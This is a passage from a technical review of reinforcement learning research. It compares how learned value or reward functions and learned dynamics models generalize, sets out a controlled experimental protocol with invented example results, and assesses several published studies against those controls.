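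These six transitions show what every action does to each light, so only one dynamics model fits, and only one value function is correct for it. But a value function that gives 0 to every state before the countdown ends also passes the Bellman test, because the reward and the estimated value of the next state are both 0 on all six transitions.

Replacing the bootstrapped targets with exact returns would rule out this mistake, but the returns might still not show which light each action switches. With two steps left and both lights off, the best return is 1 after A, 1 after B and 0 after waiting. With both on, it is 1 after every action. These six returns would be the same if A switched the right light and B the left, although the six observed next states rule out that swap. The difference matters when only the left light is on. Pressing A turns it off, leaving too little time to switch on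 both, so the best return is 0. If the actions were swapped, pressing A would turn on the right light and the return would be 1.

Cleaner targets therefore can't remove the whole gap between value functions and dynamics models. The remaining gap doesn't come from getting the objective wrong, because the learner is given the reward from the start.

Young and colleagues also tested the idea with neural networks in a 3 × 3 maze. The data included every maze with one wall, plus some transitions from mazes with two. One agent learned action values directly from the data. Two others first learned a dynamics model, then trained their action values on one-step or ten-step trajectories it generated. An agent failed if most of its 30 runs chose a wrong action in any cell of a two-wall maze.

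| Two-wall transitions in the data | No model | One-step model | Ten-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only those along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only those from the farthest cell | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The dynamics model had learned from the one-wall mazes that a wall blocks movement wherever it stands, so it could fill in the missing transitions. In larger mazes and a button-pressing game, agents with models also did better than agents that replayed stored experience, once the tasks were complex enough. An open grid where each position had its own unrelated code had no such structure to learn, and the agent with a model did worse as the grid grew.

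*World Action Planner* (2026) likewise notes that both approaches have the same information in the tabular case with one task. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes another explanation for the success of model-based agents, which is that the benefit comes from the features a network learns by predicting dynamics, and the model itself is unnecessary. This could explain some results in agents with a shared encoder, but it fits the maze experiment less well, because the value network benefited from transitions that the model generated.

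*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the contrast between values and dynamics by proving that exact action values for every state and action can contain enough information to recover the dynamics. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, values for one reward function are almost always enough. If the next state is random, the agent generally needs values for as many reward functions as there are states. The learner in the lights example had values for only six state-action pairs, and many of those values were the same.

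They then extracted dynamics models from trained value functions by searching for the dynamics that best satisfied the Bellman equation. One agent had learned to move a simulated arm's fingertip to four positions. Its action values had a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted dynamics model had an error of 0.00012. Policies trained inside that model were nearly optimal for three new goals, including reaching a particular velocity.

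Value error and dynamics error can thus differ greatly within one network, even one that never had a dynamics target. One likely reason is that values can be consistent from one step to the next but far from the true returns, like the values that were all 1.0 too high. The network's values were poor evidence of how much it had learned about the arm.

### Controls for value targets

The researcher can remove these problems one at a time:

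| Control | What it isolates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train on returns averaged over many simulated runs | The effect of bootstrapping | Many simulator steps |
| Hold the policy fixed | The effect of a changing policy | The result doesn't cover learning alongside a policy |
| Distil into a fresh network | The lasting effect of early targets | Another training run, and errors in the final values remain |
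| Add matched noise to the dynamics targets | The effect of inaccurate targets in general | A worse dynamics model than necessary |

If the simulator and policy are deterministic, one simulated run from each training state gives its exact value. Otherwise the researcher has to average many runs. For a state with a 50% chance of success, 100 runs estimate that chance with a standard error of 0.05. Doing this for 10,000 states, at 100 steps per run, takes 100 million steps, 100 times as many as the original dataset contains.

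Shorter runs take less compute but can discard information needed to tell good policies from bad ones. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that training on fixed-length segments can make the two indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

The test data also need averaged returns. If a state leads to success half the time, a perfect value function predicts 0.5, but its squared error against single outcomes is 0.25. Always predicting the average would do equally well, so the value function's measured skill on such states would be 0. If outcomes are less predictable in the new situation, measured skill falls even for a perfect value function.

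Freezing the policy stops the correct values from changing during training. The policy should also make sense in the test situation. For the robot, a scripted policy that carries the block to the bin, wherever the bin is, is better than the trained policy, which may keep going to the old spot. The same policy has to define both the training and test returns.

**Distillation.** The fresh network should have the same design as the original and train on the same states. Together with simulated returns, it divides the effect of bootstrapping into two parts. Suppose the policy is fixed and moving the bin gives these results:

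| Value network | Drop in skill |
|---|---|
| Original, trained with bootstrapping | 0.50 |
| Fresh copy of the original | 0.40 |
| Fresh network trained on averaged returns | 0.25 |

The original's early training accounts for 0.10 of the drop, and errors in its final values account for another 0.15. If the dynamics model's skill dropped by 0.10, removing both contributions would shrink the component gap for values from 0.40 to 0.15.

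The researcher can also use the averaged returns to estimate the error in the bootstrapped targets, then add matching noise to the next-state targets. If the errors had 10% of the variance of the true values, each number in the next state would get noise with 10% of that number's variance. For a block position with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 6 centimetres. Only the training targets should get the noise.

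Independent noise may be too mild a test, because it largely averages out over a million transitions. Bootstrapping errors tend to be similar in similar states, so they don't average out. A stricter test is to train a fresh dynamics model on the predictions of a mediocre one whose relative error matches that of the value targets. If the fresh model generalizes much worse, inaccurate targets can harm dynamics predictions as well as values.

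To test whether any remaining gap is specific to reward, the researcher can train another network to predict the discounted number of blocks that will land in the unrewarded tray. This target covers the same time span as the value target and requires the same knowledge of the dynamics. For a fair comparison, the scripted policy should carry blocks to the tray as often as to the bin, and landing in either should end the attempt. If the tray predictions lose as much skill as the value predictions, the difficulty lies in predicting long-run outcomes, rewarded or not.

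## Combining the controls in one experiment

To find out what each inequality contributes, a researcher has to try the controls in every combination, because the effect of one can depend on another. Suppose the robot's value function was trained with the bin in only one place. A thousand extra successes there may improve it little, but the same thousand spread over four places could improve it a lot. The researcher would then conclude that density hardly matters if they tested extra successes before widening the coverage, but that it matters a lot if they tested them afterwards.

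No published study seems to have equalised all three. Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, came close by varying coverage and reward density for agents without a dynamics model. Their agents controlled a simulated robot arm in four tasks and moved to a goal on a plane in a fifth. Corrado and Hanna made extra training data by copying stored transitions and moving the goal (or, in the fifth task, the agent). A copy that earns no reward after this change widens coverage without adding successes. In three of the arm tasks, such copies sped up learning as much as copies with the goal placed anywhere. In the other two tasks they helped less, so the extra successes mattered too.

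Corrado and Hanna also ran into two problems that affect any experiment of this kind. First, since the reward depends on the state and action, changing the number of rewards in the data also changes which states and actions the data cover. Second, the results depended on the amount of training per copy. On a task of picking up and placing an object, agents learned nothing with one update for every two copies, but reached 100% success with one update for every 16.

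### The protocol

This version of the experiment compares the robot's dynamics model with its value function.

1. Choose a deterministic simulator that provides the true state and reward and can start from any state, and give both models the oracle state.
2. Start every attempt with the block in the gripper and let a scripted policy carry it straight to the bin, which can stand in four places near the edges of the table. With 100 table cells, the value then depends on 400 combinations of gripper cell and bin place, the same number as for the gripper's next position, so neither model has more to cover.
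3. Withhold 40 combinations from each model's training data and use them as the off-distribution test. For the value function, these can be the ten cells farthest from the bin for each bin place, because routes that start elsewhere don't pass through them. Every cell, bin place and command still occurs in other combinations.
4. Before any training, fix the familiar test data, the trivial predictors and the smallest gap that would matter, such as 0.05.
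5. Give both models the same network design and input format, and choose the number of updates by the same rule, such as stopping when skill on held-out familiar data no longer improves.
6. Train the dynamics model on single steps that cover its permitted combinations evenly. Train the value function under all eight combinations of the controls below.
7. Repeat everything with several random seeds, drawing new data and new initial weights each time.

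| Control | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Density | As many attempts as the robot would normally collect | Enough attempts for the value labels to contain as much information as the dynamics labels |
| Coverage | The bin nearly always in one place | Every permitted combination of gripper cell and bin place equally common |
| Target noise | Bootstrapped targets | The returns that followed in the same attempts |

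The dynamics model stays the same in all eight conditions, so any change in the gap comes from the value function. The gap shrinks only if better data help the value function generalize. If the researcher had degraded the dynamics model's data instead, the gap could have closed without any improvement in the value function.

Adjusting one control must not alter the others. To raise density, the researcher should add attempts that start in the same cells as the old ones, in the same proportions, but at slightly different positions, which keeps coverage nearly constant. When the simulator and the policy are deterministic, the recorded returns are already exact, so the noise control requires no new data.

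The researcher should score the value function on true states, not on states predicted by the dynamics model. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) explains why this matters for reward models. When a reward model scores a predicted state, part of the error comes from the state being wrong and part from the reward model itself. Over a long plan, the total error from wrong states can grow with the square of the number of steps, while the total from the reward model itself grows only linearly.

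A short trial run can show whether the task is too easy or too hard. In Young and colleagues' mazes, every agent succeeded with full coverage and failed with no coverage, so a dynamics model made a difference only at intermediate coverage. If the value function fails completely in all eight conditions, the results will be similar regardless of the causes.

### MMBench2 and AnyGoal as testbeds

A researcher who wants to use existing tasks could start from MMBench2 or AnyGoal, but neither is ready for this experiment.

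| | MMBench2 | AnyGoal |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | On every transition, dense in some tasks and sparse in others | None, but its success rules could serve as rewards |
| True states | Available, though Hansen and Wang trained only on images | Used for all four original tasks, with 2 to 33 numbers each |
| New situations | Ten new tasks, without checks of which inputs are familiar | Eight variants that passed checks of marginal support |
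| Training data | For 20 tasks, separate sets from experts, random actions, people and other sources | Expert behaviour, with tools for collecting more |
| Error of reward predictions | Not reported | Not measured |
| Value function | None | None |

Hansen and Wang trained a reward predictor, but it shares a network with the dynamics model and also receives a written description of the task. A fair comparison would need new, separate networks. It should also use the true states instead of images, partly to reduce computing time. Their image-based model took 58 days to train on one graphics processor, so eight conditions with five seeds each would take 2,320 days at that rate.

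*AnyGoal* has the better test situations but lacks a reward. A reward for finishing the original task would fail in some variants. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent never touches the block, so a reward for pushing it onto the target would normally always be 0, and the skill score would be undefined. An alternative is to base the reward on the benchmark's planning test, where the goal is the state that a recorded attempt reached 25 steps later. On Push-T, the agent succeeds if the combined error in its own position and the block's is under 20 pixels and the block's angle is within 20 degrees of the goal. A reward of 1 for meeting this rule would work in both the original task and the variants, provided the value function receives the goal as an input.

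Push-T is a reasonable place to start because its state has only ten numbers and it has one variant without contact and two with contact. The researcher could then repeat the experiment on a few MMBench2 tasks, whose rewards were not designed for this purpose.

### Eight results and six orders

Suppose the robot experiment gives these gaps between the value function and the dynamics model. The numbers are invented.

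| Density equal | Coverage equal | Noise removed | Component gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.36 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.26 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.38 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.14 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.34 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.24 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.10 |

Together, the controls reduce the gap by 0.30. Equalising density alone reduces it by only 0.04 (from 0.40 to 0.36), but doing so once coverage is equal reduces it by 0.12 (from 0.26 to 0.14). Both figures are correct measures of density's effect, but from different starting points.

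Testing one control at a time would therefore underestimate their combined effect. The separate reductions are 0.04, 0.14 and 0.02, which add up to 0.20, while the combined reduction is 0.30. Starting with all three controls and removing one at a time would overestimate the combined effect. The gap then grows by 0.14, 0.24 or 0.04, and these add up to 0.42, more than the whole original gap.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it, avoids the choice of order by averaging over all of them. With three controls there are six orders:

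| Order of the controls | Density removes | Coverage removes | Noise control removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, coverage, noise | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Density, noise, coverage | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Coverage, density, noise | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Coverage, noise, density | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Noise, density, coverage | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Noise, coverage, density | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
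| Average | 0.087 | 0.187 | 0.027 |

The averages add up to 0.30, apart from rounding, and 0.10 of the gap is left over. Coverage accounts for nearly half of the original gap.

The researcher should publish all eight gaps along with the averages, because the averages don't show how the controls interact. Someone who already plans to collect data with the bin in many places needs to know that more attempts would then remove another 0.12, not 0.087. The shares also depend on how extensively each control was applied. If the coverage control had used two bin places instead of four, its share would probably have been smaller.

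Fixing a cause that accounts for a large share of the error may not help the robot most. Min and colleagues found that correcting the larger part of a prediction error sometimes improved the choice of actions less than correcting the smaller part. To measure the effect on the robot's success rate, the researcher still needs to replace learned components with the true ones.

A formula can't replace the experiment either. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derived an upper limit on how far an agent's predicted return can be from its real one. The limit adds the largest reward error, divided by 1 − γ, to a multiple of the largest dynamics error. It held in all 525 cases they tested, but it was a median of 29 times the real difference in one group of cases and 286 times in another, so its two terms are little help in estimating how much each model contributed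 to that difference.

Measuring the small effects in the example takes many seeds. Suppose the gap in each condition varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of the other conditions. With five seeds, the noise control's share of 0.027 has a standard error of about 0.017, so the true share could easily be zero. With 20 seeds, the standard error is about 0.008. The remaining gap is easier to measure. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.04 to 0.16 with five seeds and about 0.08 to 0.12 with 20. A researcher who wants only the remaining gap can run just the first and last conditions.

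### Learning curves

A *learning curve* shows how a model's error changes with the amount of training data. Instead of switching controls on and off, the researcher can train each model on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels and fit a curve such as

error = L + A × N^(−α),

where N is the number of labels. The exponent α gives the slope, or how fast more data help, and L is the limit that no amount of the same data would get below. If the value function has a lower α but the same L as the dynamics model, it needs more data. If its off-distribution error has a higher L, more of the same data won't close the gap.

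Timor and colleagues measured such curves for dynamics and reward in an artificial environment. Two small networks with random, frozen weights defined the true dynamics and the true reward, and networks of the same design learned to imitate them. The squared errors on held-out data were about

- 0.34 × N^(−0.11) for dynamics
- 90.4 × N^(−0.96) for reward

Ten times as much data therefore reduced the reward error by 89% and the dynamics error by only 22%. Halving the reward error took about twice as much data, while halving the dynamics error would take more than 500 times as much. Timor and colleagues point out that the reward is a single number, while the next state consists of many. Their curves have no limit L, so the low exponent for dynamics could be partly due to the error levelling off.

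With dense and accurate labels, the reward model learned much faster, which is evidence against the idea that rewards are harder to learn in general. However, the test data came from the same environment as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show which model would generalize better.

Learning curves also make it possible to match the models on familiar skill. The researcher picks the amounts of data at which both reach the same skill, then compares how much they lose off-distribution. Here are some more invented numbers:

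| Familiar skill of both models | Dynamics skill off-distribution | Value skill off-distribution | Component gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

Matching at several levels is better than matching at one. In this example the gap shrinks as both models improve, so a researcher who stopped at 0.80 would have overestimated the difference between well-trained models.

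Matching the models on skill takes far fewer conditions than the full experiment, but it doesn't identify why one model needs more data. If a value function needs 50 times as many attempts as the dynamics model needs transitions, the cause could be that successes are rare, that they all happen in one place or that the targets are noisy. The models may also reach the same skill in different ways. A dynamics model with a skill of 0.80 may predict free motion perfectly and miss every contact, while a value function with the same skill is slightly wrong everywhere.

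### Separating value learning from the policy

The best example to follow for such a study comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested whether poor value functions limit these agents' performance. They separately varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the amount used to train a policy from it, and recorded the agent's performance for each combination in a grid. If performance rises with more value data but not with more policy data, value learning is the limit. They did 15,488 training runs across eight environments, three ways of learning values and three ways of turning values into a policy, with eight seeds for each grid entry.

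How values were turned into a policy often mattered more than how they were learned. One method copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values. Another adjusts the policy's actions to raise their estimated value while staying close to the data. On a simulated walker, the copying method scored 99 and 94 with two kinds of value function, and the adjusting method scored 191 and 193 with the same two. The exception was a large maze with sparse rewards, where one kind of value function led to a score of 0 with every policy method, while another led to scores of 12 to 24.

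Park and colleagues then let trained agents practise in six of their tasks and compared their actions with an expert's. In many cases, the agents improved only on states they reached while practising. Their errors on states from the original dataset often stayed the same, whether or not those states had been used in training. This suggests that the agents had already learned about as much as they could from familiar states and were limited by how well they generalized. In another test, data from experts with noisier actions generally led to better performance because it covered more states.

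This study measured the agents' performance, not the accuracy of their value functions, and the agents had no dynamics model, so its results can't be used to calculate a component gap. The results do show that an agent with a good value function can still act badly in a new situation because its policy fails there.

The same kind of grid could have dynamics data on one axis and reward data on the other. Measuring the return in each cell would help answer which data a working agent needs most.

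Park and colleagues also found a limit to matching on familiar skill. They trained two policies to imitate the same maze data, but gave one the position coordinates in a transformed format that contained the same information. The two had nearly identical errors on familiar states, but one had a much lower error on the states they reached during testing and performed much better. A difference in input format could therefore produce a component gap even between models with equal data and equal familiar skill.

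### What the remaining gap may contain

In the invented experiment, a gap of 0.10 remains after all three controls. The two models still differ in other ways, so it is too early to attribute this gap to the nature of objectives.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The value is a more complicated function than the next state | Train on an unrewarded target of similar complexity, such as the discounted number of blocks that will land in the tray |
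| The network is too small for one of the functions | Double its size and see whether the gap changes |
| The loss suits one target better | Train both models with a second loss |
| Several reward rules fit the training data | Add distinguishing states and measure both slopes |
| The controls were incomplete | Strengthen each one and see whether the gap keeps shrinking |

Some of the coverage share may also be due to ambiguity about what the reward depends on. Putting the bin in four places widens coverage, but it also provides evidence that the reward depends on the bin and not on a spot on the table. The researcher can separate the two effects by adding transitions in which the bin has moved but both rules predict the same reward.

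Complexity is a likely cause in most robot tasks, because dynamics often divide into simple local parts while values don't. *MoCoDA* (2022) proves that a dynamics model made of such parts can generalize to combinations missing from its training data. Training a value function directly on the same data doesn't achieve this, though the paper notes that value functions sometimes generalize well for other reasons.

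Its solution is to create new combinations of states and actions, predict their results with the dynamics model, label them with the known reward and train the value function on the labeled transitions. The researcher could do the same with the robot. If the remaining gap disappeared, its cause would have been a lack of transitions in new situations rather than a mistaken objective.

An intrinsic difference becomes plausible if the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold of 0.05 chosen in advance, and if the gap remains with larger networks, more data and added distinguishing states. The gap should also be smaller for the unrewarded tray, and the result should hold for several tasks. Even then, if the data are neutral, a difference between the bin and the tray probably means that the two targets were not well matched, so the researcher should check the matching before drawing a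 conclusion about objectives.

The evidence would count against an intrinsic difference if the whole interval lay between −0.05 and 0.05, or if the tray predictions had the same gap as the value predictions. An interval from 0.04 to 0.16, as in the example with five seeds, would be inconclusive.

The final check repeats the experiment with a reward model in place of the value function. The noise control now corrects wrong reward labels. The reward depends on 400 combinations of block cell and bin place, so the rest of the design can stay much the same. If the gap appears for values but not for immediate rewards, the difficulty lies in predicting long-term reward, not in learning the objective.

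## Checking published comparisons against these controls

Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence about the component gap has to come from studies designed for other purposes. Six questions help to judge what such a study can show:

- Did the researchers measure each model's error, or only how well the agent did its task?
- Did they report skill scores, or only raw errors?
- How many informative labels did each model receive?
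- Did the training data cover the inputs that matter to each model?
- How accurate were the training targets?
- Did the test give the agent enough information to find the right answer?

The last question matters because even a perfect learner would fail some tests. Suppose the robot has only earned rewards for dropping blocks in the bin, and the test rewards it for pushing them off the table. If nobody tells the robot about the new rule, it can't know the rule before it sees a reward, so its failure isn't evidence that reward models generalize badly.

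### MuZero on new levels and new tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model. The model learns an internal state from which it can predict future rewards, values and the actions that planning would choose, but it isn't trained to predict the next state. Anand and colleagues also trained versions with an extra, *self-supervised* loss, which trains the model to predict something about future images.

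They first used Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new levels. The scores below are averages, scaled so that 0 and 1 are each game's reference minimum and maximum.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar agent without a model | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| MuZero, also reconstructing images | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
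| MuZero, also telling true future images from false ones | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| MuZero, also predicting its own future codes | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

Predicting future codes raised the score on new levels by 0.14 and the score on training levels by 0.07, so about half of the improvement on new levels came from playing better everywhere. This share varies between games. With the loss for telling true images from false ones, the score in Chaser rose from 0.24 to 0.89 on new levels and almost as much, from 0.28 to 0.89, on training levels. In Jumper, the same loss raised the score from 0.32 to 0.78 on new levels but only from 0.75 to 0.89 on training levels.

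The number of training levels mattered even more. MuZero scored 0.07 on new levels after training on 10 levels, 0.29 after 100, 0.50 after 500 and 0.68 with unlimited levels, while its training score stayed between 0.71 and 0.73. The self-supervised losses added at most 0.06 with 10 levels, but between 0.11 and 0.18 with 100. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from one seed each. Extra supervision thus helped much more when training covered more levels, an interaction that varying one control at a time would not reveal.

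Procgen is a fair test of generalization because the rules for earning rewards stay the same in new levels. But Anand and colleagues reported only game scores, which can't show which part of the agent failed.

The second test used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In its ML-10 version, MuZero trained on ten tasks and was then tested on new ones with different reward functions. It succeeded 97.6% of the time on the training tasks and 26.5% on the new ones. Adding self-supervised losses didn't help, and success rates on the new tasks were between 17% and 25%. The MuZero figures come from only two seeds.

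The test replaced the function that the reward model had learned but kept the physics of the arm the same, so a dynamics model would have an advantage even if both models generalized equally well. The agent got no description of the new tasks. Its input included the last 15 images and its past rewards, which gave it some clues, but a reward model that had learned all ten training rules perfectly still wouldn't know the rule for an eleventh task. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent's knowledge of the arm generalized better than its learned objective.

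Two other results from the same study are consistent with this interpretation. When Anand and colleagues kept the task and changed only the goal, MuZero succeeded 100% of the time on all three tasks they tried, though it received states instead of images. After 10 million more frames of training on the new ML-10 tasks, its success rate on them rose from 26.5% to 94.1%. That training provided both new rewards and new experience of the dynamics, so the improvement doesn't show which the agent had lacked.

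Anand and colleagues suggest four reasons for the weak transfer:

- The training data were biased towards the training tasks, so the world model may be inaccurate elsewhere.
- The model learned from task-specific signals, so it may represent mainly the features that those tasks required.
- During the extra training, the agent still had to discover the reward function, even if it already knew the dynamics. The exploration this takes may be the main bottleneck.
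- A history of 15 frames may be too short for working out what the task is.

The first two reasons concern the world model, and the other two concern missing information about the task. None of the four requires learned rewards to generalize worse than learned dynamics. To separate the two pairs, a researcher could give the planner the true reward function for each new task. This is hard with MuZero, because its internal state may leave out information that the new reward depends on. Anand and colleagues mention an earlier agent, by Sekar and colleagues, that receives the reward function at test time.

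### A reward that carries over to a new scene

In *RoboScape-R*, Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies inside a world model that also supplies the reward. One network uses the robot's action to predict the next camera image and a "done" signal for whether the task is complete. A second network generates a video of the task from a written instruction, and the frame where the task is complete becomes the goal image. The robot gets one reward for making the current image resemble the goal image and another when the done signal passes a threshold.

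Tang and colleagues compared this reward with two others fitted to hand-designed reward labels. One was an extra output on the world model's internal codes, and the other was a separate small network that scored images. They plotted all the rewards for a successful attempt to pick up and place an object in a new scene. The world model's reward and the simulator's own rule both worked well there, the extra output did worse, and the separate network did worst.

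Tang and colleagues attribute this result to data, so it may not show that knowledge of the world generalizes and learned rewards don't. They say the separate network gave a meaningless reward because it hadn't trained on the new scene, and that the world model generalized because it had trained on so much. The world model's training set had about 51 million short clips from 64 of their 80 scenes. The main text gives no figure for the separate network's data.

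The new scene may also have been less new to the world model. The main text describes test scenes with unseen objects and unseen combinations of familiar objects and containers, while the supplement describes only unseen combinations of familiar ones.

A reward curve from one successful attempt is weak evidence, because a "reward" that simply rose with time would also look good, even though it would be just as high when the robot dropped the object. Failed attempts are needed to reveal false positives, and a skill score is needed to compare the rewards with predictions of the next image.

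The result doesn't clearly show that learned rewards are at a disadvantage either. Tang and colleagues' done signal is trained on labels that mark when a task is complete, although they call their reward unsupervised. Part of the reward that carried over was therefore a learned judgement of success, from a network trained on a huge amount of video. The extra output used the same network's codes and still did worse, so shared features alone can't explain the difference. The extra output might have had fewer labels, or labels that were harder to fit.

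The policies' success rates have a similar problem, because the policy trained in the world model practised in several additional scenes while the one trained in the simulator practised in only one. OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot policy, successfully picked and placed objects in new scenes 84.1% of the time after practising in the world model and 54.5% after practising in the simulator. In the original scene, the rates were close, at 95.5% and 92.5%.

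A fair comparison would require training every reward model on the same labelled scenes, and then measuring reward and image errors on successful and failed attempts in the same withheld scenes.

### A text-game world model and its critic

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, worked with language-model agents in text games. In one game, ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. It earns a reward of 1 if it finishes within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. The world model predicts the text the game prints after each action, and the critic estimates the agent's chance of success.

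For a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a world model on 48,000 transitions and tested it on 1,500 others:

| Next text | Share of test transitions | Predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from what the agent has already seen | 71% | 99.7% |
| Reveals objects the agent hasn't seen | 20% | 26% |
| "Nothing happens" | 9% | Not given |

The 26% isn't a failure to generalize, because the text before the agent opens a cabinet doesn't determine what is inside, and even a perfect model couldn't reliably predict it. Meta-World's unseen reward functions are the equivalent case for reward models. A fairer test would score the probabilities that the model assigns to different objects. On one such measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.81 at predicting whether the needed object would be there, up from 0.62 before training.

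Gao and colleagues took 195 pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success, and the critic's values put 57% of the pairs in the right order. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 99.7%, because guessing would order half the pairs correctly but would almost never produce the exact text of an observation.

The critic's test labels were noisy too, because Gao and colleagues estimated each action's chance of success from only three continuations of the game. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%. When three continuations of each give different success rates, the better action has the higher rate only about 63% of the time, so even a perfect critic would score about 63% on such pairs. The critic did much better on clear cases, correctly ordering 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none.

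The training data favoured the world model as well. The world model learned from a full text after every action, while the critic learned from one outcome per game. Also, 44% of the world model's transitions showed the results of actions the agent had considered but not taken, whereas the critic learned only from states the agent reached. The evaluation pooled 140 games in familiar rooms with 134 in unfamiliar ones, so it is not known how much either model's skill dropped in unfamiliar rooms.

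Gao and colleagues also ran half of the replacement test, using true next states in place of predicted ones. At each step, the agent considered four sampled actions and took the one whose next state had the highest critic value. It succeeded 66.4% of the time with predicted next states and 70.4% with true ones, compared with 56.9% when it took the most common of the four actions. The true next states also included an updated list of available actions, which the predicted ones lacked. With the true text but the old list, success was 65.3%, so errors in the predicted text seem to have had very little effect on success. No test replaced the critic's values with true chances of success, so the effect of the critic's errors is unknown.

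In another experiment, using ScienceWorld, a harder text game about school science, Gao and colleagues froze a world model after its initial training while the policy and critic kept learning. The frozen model's predictions became less accurate as the policy changed. They also tested how often the predictions and the critic together picked the better of two actions, using the pairs where the critic's values differed most. Late in training, the choice was right in 53–64% of cases with the frozen model and 88–93% with a model that kept learning from new experience. This comparison used one run of each, and the policies and critics also developed differently.

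### Dynamics and reward errors on the same predictions

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for the type of recurrent world model that Dreamer uses. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks, with five seeds each, and added a decoder that translates the model's codes into body positions. They then compared the model's predictions over 50 steps with the simulator's results for the same actions. In one condition, the model received a real image after every step, so it only had to predict one step ahead. In the other, it predicted all 50 steps without receiving new images.

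| Prediction | With real images | Imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, familiar start | Accurate | Error grows |
| Positions, unfamiliar start | Large error at first, which then falls | Error grows |
| Rewards, all starts together | Accurate on average | Too high |

The same reward model was thus accurate on average when real images corrected the state, but overestimated rewards when they didn't. Berger and colleagues found that imagined trajectories drifted towards situations that were common in the training data, even when the real trajectory went elsewhere. Because a well-trained agent produces much of that data, the common situations tend to have high rewards. The reward model may therefore have predicted the right reward for a state that the dynamics model got wrong. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* separates this inherited error from the reward model's own error.

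Berger and colleagues didn't report reward errors separately for familiar and unfamiliar starts, so their results don't give a component gap. They also averaged signed errors, so overestimates could cancel underestimates. They chose the unfamiliar starts by how much five extra networks' predictions of the next state differed, which selects for difficult dynamics but not necessarily for difficult rewards.

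A researcher could extend the experiment fairly easily by scoring the reward model on states corrected by real images and reporting both models' skill separately for familiar and unfamiliar starts. This would measure the total effect but not the controlled one.

### The studies against the controls

The table answers the questions for these studies and for the main experiments from earlier sections. For density, coverage and target noise, "Yes" means a study made the factor equal for the dynamics model and the reward model or value function. "Partly" means it varied or checked the factor without making it equal. Most of the studies measured only one kind of model or only the agent's success.

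| Study | Errors measured | Density | Coverage | Target noise | Enough information in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues, Procgen | Neither | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Anand and colleagues, new Meta-World tasks | Neither | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Tang and colleagues | Reward curves for one attempt | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Gao and colleagues | Dynamics and value, familiar and new rooms pooled | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
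| Berger and colleagues | Dynamics and reward, only dynamics split by familiarity | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hansen and Wang | Dynamics | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| *AnyGoal* | Dynamics | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, reward smoothing | Reward, familiar data only | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Koch and colleagues, CoinRun | Neither | No | Partly | No | Only with moved coins in training |
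| Lyle and colleagues, distillation | Neither | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Young and colleagues, mazes | Neither | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Corrado and Hanna, copied transitions | Neither | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues, text environments | Reward | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Timor and colleagues, learning curves | Dynamics and reward, familiar data only | Partly | No shift tested | Yes | Yes |
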